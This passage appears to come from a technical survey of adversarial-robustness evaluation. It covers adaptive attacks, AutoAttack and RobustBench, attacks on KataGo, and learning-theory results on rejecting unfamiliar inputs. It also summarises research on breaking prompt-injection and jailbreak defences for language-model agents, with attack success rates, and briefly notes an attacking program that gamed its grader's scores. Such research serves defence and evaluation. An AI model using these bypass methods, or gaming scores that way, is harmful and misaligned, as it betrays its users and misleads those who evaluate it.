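| Compare with a black-box attack | The black-box attack does better | The black-box attack is also weak |
| Try random changes within the budget | They find errors that the gradient attack missed | Harmful changes exist but are too rare to find by chance |
| Add steps and random restarts | Success keeps rising | Every run gets stuck for the same reason |

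The first check applies the reasoning used earlier for the confidence-calibrated classifier: an attack with no limit should always succeed, so a failure points to a faulty search. The developers of the error-correcting defence misread a version of this check. They cited falling accuracy at larger budgets as evidence of genuine robustness, but their results still showed nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, so a classifier has to give them all the same label and, with ten equally common classes, can be right only 10% of the time.

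Black-box comparisons are often weaker than they look. In a common kind, the tester finds adversarial examples for a separately trained copy of the network and tries them on the original. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that the five signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case, but researchers later commonly treated a defence that showed none of them as free of the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that checking for the five signs is not enough to determine whether a defence obfuscates gradients.

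An attack with the wrong objective can also pass every check in the table. The defence with a separate detector for each class was simple, its gradients seemed sound, and its developers had designed an attack specifically for it. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attack. But the developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising all the scores together without changing the label. An attack that targeted each wrong class in turn reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

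*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) describes a different kind of check, which plants special examples in the training data and uses them as worst-case probes of the finished network. The audit found systematic weaknesses that standard tests had missed, both in defences with proofs and in those without.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapting an attack by hand takes skill and time, and developers have little incentive to defeat their own work. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which leaves developers fewer choices. It combines four attacks, with settings fixed for all networks and datasets. Two are versions of PGD that have different objectives and adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an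 error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs.

Using several attacks helps even when each has a similar success rate, because they may succeed on different images. An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all of them. For a test set of n images with true labels y and a set of attacks A, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \min_{a\in A} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x))=y\right] \;\le\; \min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x))=y\right]$$

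The left side is the accuracy that AutoAttack reports, and the right side is the accuracy under the best single attack. If two attacks each make the model misclassify a different half of the images, the left side is zero and the right side is 50%.

AutoAttack made repeat testing possible on a larger scale. Croce and Hein used it to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, reports that the original tests had overstated most of these models' accuracy under attack by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench then made AutoAttack the standard test for its public leaderboard, which covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each model, the leaderboard gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate, which may come from another attack.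 The second figure is useful because a standard attack can miss adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences they tested. A defence described in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) supports this. The developer adds a dummy class to the network that an altered image can easily reach. AutoAttack searches for any label other than the true one, so it moves the image into the dummy class and counts that as a success. The system treats the dummy class as harmless, so AutoAttack overestimates the defence's robustness, possibly by a large margin. Tests of a system with a "background" or "unknown" class should likewise specify which outputs the attack counts as errors.

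For more conventional networks, AutoAttack has held up fairly well. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled a larger pool of attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. If d(x) is the smallest change that any attack in the pool finds for image x, the accuracy at every budget ε follows from one set of runs:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[d(x) > \varepsilon\right]$$

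They call this curve the attack frontier. They used 17 robust networks to choose combinations of attacks, then tested the combinations on 13 other robust networks. With 12,000 queries per image (each a forward or backward pass through the network), the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks for L∞ changes, 12 for L2 and all 13 for L1.

The differences were usually small. On those 13 networks, AutoAttack achieved 98.3% to 99.7% of the whole pool's reduction in accuracy for L∞ changes, averaged over budgets. For L2 changes, its lowest figure was 93.7%. Most of these networks came from adversarial training, which leaves useful gradients, so the result does not extend to designs like the dummy class. The frontier is the best result from one pool of attacks, and a new attack could lower it.

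A more serious problem is that RobustBench uses AutoAttack scores to rank networks at a single budget. When Scionis and colleagues changed the L2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. The top network on the leaderboard may therefore be the wrong choice against an attacker with a different budget.

### The same faults in tests of language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for large language models. Most of the defences they tested try to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's. The others try to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce material its developer has forbidden. Many of the defences' developers had tested them on fixed collections of old attack texts,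 or with general search programs that were not adapted to the defence.

The 12 defences fall into four groups: those that add instructions to the model's prompt, those that train the model on known attacks, those that filter the text with a separate detector, and those that rely on a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues attacked them using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers, choosing whichever seemed most promising for each defence. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

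Much of the detail comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which a model uses tools such as email. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of a fixed attack and the evolutionary search for two models. The search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed → search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed |
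|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 39 |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 58 |

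The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used that attack to test a new defence on that model would have reported no successful attacks, although the search broke the system in three quarters of the scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this conclusion well, but on GPT-5 Mini, the prompting defence Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect the search would also defeat GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget, though they did not test this. They also say that results vary considerably between runs of the search. PIGuard seems to offer some protection on both models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

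MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions in the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of the defence. A test that hid the defence from the attacker would have measured only the lower rate.

### What people find that a search misses

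Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The participants did not know whether they faced a defence, or which one, and they defeated every challenge. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also tested with the evolutionary search, which succeeded in 69% of them.

This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most human attempts failed. The success rate per submission ranged from about zero to 44%, depending on the model and the defence, and was sometimes higher with a defence than without one. These rates mix experts with beginners and include repeated submissions, so they are a poor basis for ranking defences. For security, it matters more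 that at least one participant succeeded in each scenario.

People had added little to attacks on image classifiers, because PGD finds harmful patterns of tiny pixel changes far better than a person can. Gradients are an unreliable guide for attacks on text, because text consists of separate words, and changing one may alter the model's behaviour a lot or not at all. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, the attacking program also has little basis for ranking failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, but such ratings are imperfect. In a related experiment, the attacking program learned to earn high scores without achieving the real goal.

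A person can read the model's response, guess why the attempt failed and try a quite different idea. People also know what kinds of request look normal in an office, which helps them write something that neither the model nor a filter flags as suspicious. The search tried many approaches, but Nasr and colleagues noticed none that was entirely new. A crowd also starts from hundreds of different ideas, and the contest cannot show how much of the gap was due to creativity and how much to the number of people. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attempts, so a more recent model might close some of the gap.

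### Go programs that had trained against their attackers

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to defeat it. The attacker steers the game towards a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudges. It could win even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

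KataGo's developers responded by adversarially training it on the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on the improved versions. Researchers continued training an earlier attacker against the December 2023 version, and the resulting attacker won 65% of its games. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attacker to the training data. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was now searching 65,536 positions per move instead of 4,096. This attacker still used a ring, but a larger and more oblong one.

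A test with the old attackers would have measured only whether KataGo had learned from its past defeats. The new attackers won less often than the original had against the undefended program, so the defence had some effect, and the researchers think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But each round left a variation that KataGo had not seen. An attacker in Go can play any legal move, so these results are closer to the problem of arbitrary inputs than tests with a small pixel budget.

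### Which defences get a second test

Researchers may choose weak defences to attack, and attacks that fail may never be published. If so, all these counts, including "13 out of 13", are weak evidence of how often published defences fail in general.

The objection is weaker against the 2018 study, which took all nine defences at one conference that met its criteria. Seven of the nine had obfuscated gradients, and that figure does not depend on which defences looked easy to break. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences before attacking them and reported every result. They required each defence to have passed review at a leading conference, and when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. The 13 are not a random sample, but this procedure rules out the worst kind of selection, in which researchers attack many defences and report only the ones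 they break.

The 12 language-model defences are a less representative set. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the model plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an attack on such a system is certain to fail. They point out that these designs suit only some tasks and make the system less useful. Still, the omission means that the results apply to defences that let untrusted text influence the model's actions, not to every possible design.

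The selection of defences matters less when the question is whether a kind of test can be trusted. A single defence that withstands a fixed attack and then fails against an adaptive one shows that the fixed attack can mislead. There are now dozens of examples, from several kinds of system.

A successful attack refutes the claim about the defence, but not necessarily the idea behind it. One of the 13 defences deleted random pixels and reconstructed the image before classifying it. Its accuracy fell from 35% to 15% in the repeat test. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked only the classifier, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, which is unusual for a network without adversarial training. Training on damaged images had apparently helped a little, though much less than the published figure suggested.

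A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the defence may be strong or the attacker may have missed something. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested defences against printed patterns that hide a person from a camera system. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed some of them but largely failed against PAD. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complicated image-segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to calculate. In 2018, several defences seemed strong for the same reason until someone found a way around the gradient problem. Zmask and Jedi also withstood adaptive attacks, but for a better reason. They detect features that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who removes those features also weakens the patch. However, even against ordinary patches, both were much worse than PAD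 at keeping people detectable.

Tramèr and colleagues gave reasons for thinking that 37% was close to the true figure for the defence with a separate detector for each class. The defence was simple, its gradients seemed sound, and doubling the attack's steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. This evidence makes a hidden weakness less likely, but the team acknowledged that without a proof the estimate would always depend on the attacks they had tried.

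A defence that survives a careful repeat test has been shown to work only under the original threat model. Most of the image studies made the attacker stronger but still started from familiar test images. The claim for adversarial training held up in the 2018 study, but it did not cover the unfamiliar starting points that Sehwag and colleagues used a year later.

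## Theorems about arbitrary test inputs

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A theorem can settle whether one exists, because its proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. Some theorems about unfamiliar inputs establish limits on what any classifier or detector can do. Others give guarantees, but only for systems that may abstain and that see a batch of test inputs before deciding which to reject.

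### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

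For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. While that pattern stays the same, the network's class scores follow a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. The number of patterns is finite, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Now multiply all the values of an input x by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it, and the scaled input must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on every class score changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing score pulls away from the others. For that class k,

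$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of V in the same region, because their scores would then grow at the same rate and neither could outgrow the other. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. "Almost every direction" also excludes directions in which two classes' scores tie for the fastest growth.

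Suppose a network has two classes, and in the last region their scores are 0.8α and 0.3α + 1. The first class leads by 0.5α − 1. At α = 1 the lead is −0.5, so the network predicts the second class with 62% confidence. It predicts the first class with 98.2% confidence at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20. The ODIN detector's temperature of 1,000 divides the lead by 1,000, which raises the α needed for 98.2% confidence to about 8,000. Confidence still approaches 100% as α grows, so a confidence threshold cannot catch such inputs.

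But pixel values have a maximum, so an attacker cannot scale an image without limit, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains. They multiplied random noise by the smallest α that made a network 99.9% confident, then moved any value outside the valid range to the nearest end of that range. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained using ACET, their proposed remedy. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

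| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: median α needed | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Ordinary: over 95% confident after the values are moved back | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ACET: median α needed | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| ACET: over 95% confident after the values are moved back | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks stayed confident about nearly all of these images, which are valid inputs. At a scale of 8.1, about seven in eight pixel values reach the maximum, so a typical image would be mostly white with darker specks.

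ACET, short for adversarial confidence enhancing training, resembles the method that Augustin and colleagues later used with photographs. An attack alters noise images to raise the network's confidence, and training then lowers it. On noise images altered this way, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 1.00, and the ACET network 0.11, close to the 0.10 of a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes. Training on noise without attacking it left the average at 0.99. ACET did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it protects much less well against unfamiliar photographs than against images near noise, and its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was still 0.76.

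A different architecture can avoid the theorem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds an extra class whose score depends on the squares of the network's features. Far from the data, this score outgrows the linear scores of the ordinary classes, and Rashid and colleagues prove that a ReLU network then assigns inputs in almost every direction to the extra class. They also note that the theorem does not apply to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, because their scores stay bounded. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, but the one that Gupta and colleagues attacked was still highly confident about nearly black images. A network can therefore avoid arbitrarily high confidence infinitely far from the data and still be wrong about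 valid images.

### One mistake, repeated

Suppose a classifier errs on one familiar input in a thousand. An attacker who finds one of those errors can submit that input a thousand times, making the error rate on that batch 100%. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to explain why a classifier that must always answer cannot guarantee a low error rate on arbitrary inputs. Only a classifier that makes no mistakes would be safe, and a finite set of training examples usually cannot guarantee one because it leaves some labels undetermined.

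Allowing the classifier to abstain is not enough. If the developer fixes the rejection rule before the test inputs arrive, the attacker can look for a mistake that the rule accepts and repeat it. Learning a rule that accepts no mistakes takes a very large number of examples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Jyrki Kivinen that it takes exponentially many even when the task is to recognise rectangles.

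They demonstrated the attack on handwritten letters. For each of eight lower-case letters, they took the first example that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 variants, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to abstain, had an error rate below 1% when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters, but it misclassified the repeated letters. A program trained to tell the test batch from the training data did much better, because the batch contained thousands of nearly identical images. Such a batch is unusually easy to detect, and a careful attacker would use many different mistakes.

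These arguments imply that any guarantee against arbitrary change must either assume some structure in the problem or let the system abstain on some inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes this choice and extends abstention to programs that learn by imitating an expert's actions.

### Learning to reject what training never included

An open-world system can reject inputs, but its training data may contain no examples of what it should reject. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a detector can succeed without such examples. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, performs as close as we like to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

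Without restrictions on the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, it is not learnable for any class of detectors that can make a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The obstacle is overlap. Imagine a plain red disc that turns up both among traffic signs and among shop logos. Rejecting it is costly if most such discs are signs, and accepting it is costly if most are logos. Since the training data contain no logos, the detector cannot know which is more common. In symbols, learnability requires that

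$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where α is now the share of unfamiliar inputs, h is a detector together with its classifier, R^in and R^out are its error costs on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and R^α is the weighted total. One system can avoid every error on signs by accepting the disc, and another can avoid every error on logos by rejecting it, so the right side is zero. No single system can do both, so the left side is positive.

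OOD detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors that have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because an interval can include or exclude each of two points in any combination but can't include the outer two of three points while leaving out the middle one. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. But in OOD detection, roughly, unfamiliar inputs may sit in any gap between familiar ones, and rules of limited flexibility cannot exclude every gap.

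For detectors built from fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee has no practical use for them. A detector could memorise its training images and reject everything else, but this would work only after it had seen nearly every image that can occur, and there are 256^3,072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

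Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. If the familiar data come from a known, finite list of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be close to the best for the familiar data and for all the unfamiliar distributions that might accompany them. They argue that images that clearly differ in content and style can meet such conditions. Naturally occurring images may all be of this kind, but an attacker can choose unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. They advise against expecting a detector that works everywhere. Similar impossibility results hold for AUROC.

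*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learning, where one number of examples must suffice for every problem, from non-uniform learning, where the number may depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. However, a developer who does not know which problem an attacker will pose still can't tell how many examples are enough.

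### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

When an attacker slightly alters a real stop sign, a system can respond safely by rejecting the sign or by reading it correctly. According to *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021), rejecting it is easier by only a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if computing time does not matter.

A detector is robust at budget ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers and withstands changes to x of up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. When the input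 is within ε/2 of x, the search must succeed because the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it must be right.

The search would take far too long for a neural network, so nobody would deploy this classifier, but it is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a budget of 2.9, measured by the total change to the image. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. An MNIST detector was claimed to tolerate changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

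Either these developers had made a breakthrough in classification without noticing, or their attacks were too weak. Tramèr thinks the second is far more likely because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. The argument's one gap is that an impossibly slow classifier might be much easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this because adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that data, not computing power, limits robust classification. Results for defences with proofs fit the theorem closely. One detector had a proven accuracy of 37% at budget 8, close to the best proven accuracy for a classifier at budget 4, which was 39%.

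The theorem covers only changes that have a proper distance measure, and the usual measure for printed patches, their size, is not one. It also assumes that the detector should accept the unaltered input, so it does not show how hard it is to withstand attacks that start from shop logos.

### Letting the system decide last

The repeated-mistake attack works because the attacker chooses inputs after the developer has finalized the whole system. Goldwasser and colleagues let the system see the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to reject. This gives them a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, without a perturbation budget.

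They call the goal PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which may be anything at all. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and produces a classifier and a set of inputs that it is willing to classify. It succeeds if

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here rej_P is the share of new inputs from P that the system rejects, and err_Q is the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and misclassifies. ε is a failure rate here, not a perturbation budget, and δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. The definition limits rejections on P but not on Q because Q may contain nothing familiar, and then it may be right to reject everything.

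A simple example is learning an interval on a line, where inputs inside the interval are positive and those outside are negative. If the positive training examples lie at 4, 5 and 6 and the nearest negative ones at 2 and 9, the interval must start between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A system that rejects inputs in those two gaps makes no errors. The problem is harder when every training example is negative, because a short interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. A system that couldn't see the test inputs would have to reject every gap or risk an attacker putting all the inputs in the gap that contains the interval. If it can see them, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the system makes at most k errors.

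Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of yes-or-no classifiers with a finite VC dimension d:

1. Train a classifier h from the class that labels all n training examples correctly.
2. Collect n unlabelled test inputs, all of them accepted for now.
3. Find a rival classifier in the same class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
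4. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and go back to step 3.
5. Otherwise stop, and label the inputs that remain with h.

Ordinary training can do step 3. The developer makes an artificial dataset in which each training example appears n + 1 times with h's label and each accepted test input appears once with the opposite label. The classifier that best fits this dataset is the rival.

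The algorithm keeps errors low because the true labelling f belongs to the class and agrees with the training data, so f is itself a possible rival. When Rejectron stops, no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, and neither does f. Few familiar inputs suffer, because Rejectron never rejects a training example and each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, which limits it to 1/ε rounds. A region built from so few simple rules, and containing none of n random examples from P, is unlikely to contain many further examples from P. Up to logarithms, the rejection rate on familiar inputs is at most about d/(nε). Lowering ε thus reduces errors and raises rejections, and the two balance at

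$$\epsilon \approx \sqrt{d/n}$$

A stronger version of the theorem covers a white-box attacker. The developer first trains h, and a genuine test batch is then drawn from P. The attacker knows the training data, the true labelling, h, the genuine batch and Rejectron's code, and can replace any number of the test inputs with anything before Rejectron runs. Because Rejectron is deterministic, the attacker can compute in advance which inputs it will reject. The bound still holds, with high probability over the genuine samples, for every possible altered batch at once.

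### What the guarantee is worth

For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the square root of d/n is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the system would misclassify at most 1% of the batch and reject about 1% of familiar inputs. With both included, and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem for the white-box attacker bounds each rate at 5.9%. The theorem for future inputs from Q gives weaker bounds of about 20% for errors and 10% for rejections. To lower the white-box bounds to 1%, the developer would need about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs.

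When the test data come from P, ordinary learning needs far less data, because its error shrinks like d/n, or 0.01% in the example, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning cannot match this rate. For some classes, every learner has a combined rate of errors and rejections of at least a constant times the square root of d/n, however many unlabelled inputs it sees. A second lower bound shows that PQ learning in the white-box setting also needs a test batch of the order of d/ε² inputs.

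The guarantee limits how many errors the batch contains but doesn't stop every attack. A batch of 100,000 could still contain 5,900 misclassified inputs. Rejectron also stops as soon as no rival classifier disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, so it may well accept a single altered sign among 100,000 ordinary ones. It defeats spammers who depend on volume, but it can miss an attacker who needs only one success.

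The guarantee also depends on several conditions, and a self-driving car meets few of them. The first is that test inputs must be processed in a batch. A moderation service can run Rejectron over each day's uploads and send the rejected ones to human reviewers, even if it had to make an initial decision on each upload immediately. A car has to decide whether to brake before it can collect thousands more images of signs.

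The true labelling must also stay the same between training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a change in the law on which images are illegal would break this assumption. Every input must have a correct label, too. A shop logo has one if theVTask is to say whether an image is a stop sign, but not if the task is to say which of 43 signs it shows. A variant called URejectron uses no labels when it decides what to reject, so it works with any number of classes, but it needs a more powerful training routine and may reject more than necessary.

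The developer must also know a class of classifiers that contains the true labelling and has a small VC dimension d. If the best classifier in the class errs on up to a share η of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can always keep both its error rate on the test data and its rejection rate on familiar inputs below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. For modern neural networks, the size of d is a bigger problem, because it typically grows at least in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters. With ten million parameters and n = 50,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 14, so the bound is about 1,400% and guarantees nothing.

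Finally, the system may reject a great deal. The rejection rate on the test distribution satisfies

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{TV}$$

where the last term, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If an attacker replaces 30% of a batch, Rejectron may reject that 30% and, in the worked example, another 5.9% consisting of genuine inputs. The attacker therefore can't flood the service with strange inputs to make it turn most honest users away. But the 5.9% is an average over all honest inputs. A kind of sign that makes up 3% of traffic could fall entirely within it, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections may fall unevenly on different groups of people.

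### A fixed price for abstaining

The square root in Rejectron's bound comes from limiting errors and rejections separately. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid it by charging a fixed price c for each abstention, where a wrong answer costs 1. Their algorithm also sees the test batch first. It considers every classifier that fits the training data, works out how badly h would do if that classifier were the truth, and chooses its abstentions to make the worst case as cheap as possible. All the quantities in this calculation are known, so the algorithm does not need to learn where P and Q differ. The expected cost per input is at most

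$$c\,|P-Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

The first term is roughly the loss of a system that knew which inputs were unfamiliar and abstained on exactly those. The second is the usual added loss from learning from a finite sample. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this second term is 0.4%, constants included. If abstaining is penalized a tenth as much as an error and the distance between P and Q is 0.3, the total is 3.4%. Nearly the same bound holds against a white-box attacker who replaces 30% of the batch.

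The improvement over Rejectron is possible because the loss depends only on how the system handles the test inputs. PQ learning also requires the system to accept most new inputs from P, even if the test batch contains none. Kalai and Kanade show that their guarantee implies PQ bounds similar to Rejectron's, but the reverse does not hold. They also extend the method to linear regression, where the system predicts a number.

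A single penalty for every abstention suits a moderation service, where each one takes a few minutes of someone's time. It suits a car less well, because ignoring a logo is harmless but ignoring a stop sign may cause a crash. Kalai and Kanade also point out that their algorithms are not robust to small perturbations in the usual sense, though the algorithms may abstain on the altered inputs.

### Accepting or refusing the whole batch

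Rejectron and the classification algorithm of Kalai and Kanade both rely on a routine that finds the best-fitting classifier for any labelled dataset. This problem is NP-hard for many simple classes of classifiers, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Developers could substitute ordinary neural network training, but the theorems would no longer apply.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain fast algorithms by requiring less of the learner. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner examines the unlabelled test batch and either rejects the whole batch or accepts it and outputs a classifier. The learner must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability. Soundness requires that if it accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε. Completeness requires that it accept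 if the test inputs follow the training distribution.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of the input values, of their squares, of products of pairs and so on up to a chosen order. If any moment of the test batch differs clearly from the training distribution's, the learner refuses to label the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the label. This works for classes whose members lie between two simple polynomials that are close together on average. The average squared gap between those polynomials is a combination of moments, so if the moments match, the gap stays small on the test data too.

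For a rule that divides the inputs by a flat boundary through the origin, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of input values and with 1/ε, provided the training data follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Even under this assumption, some classes remain hard. Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner needs time exponential in N to recognise arbitrary convex shapes in N dimensions, while an ordinary learner needs time exponential in roughly the square root of N.

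TDS learning suits a hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic model will work on its own patients, but it is less useful against attackers. Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so an attacker who can add enough unusual inputs may be able to make the system reject everyone's inputs. Soundness, like Rejectron's bound, limits only the average error, so a few attacks can succeed while the average stays within ε.

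Later work has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first PQ learners for flat boundaries and similar classes that run reasonably fast without the best-fit routine, and the results also hold for adversarially chosen test inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives another PQ learner, which fits a polynomial to the training data and then compares unlabelled training and test inputs to decide which regions to reject. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to build a PQ learner from a TDS learner by running the latter separately on different regions of the input space and rejecting only the regions that fail. Klivans and colleagues had already shown that PQ learning implies TDS learning, so refusing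 whole batches is no easier in general than rejecting single inputs. Its apparent speed advantage comes largely from the assumptions about the training data.

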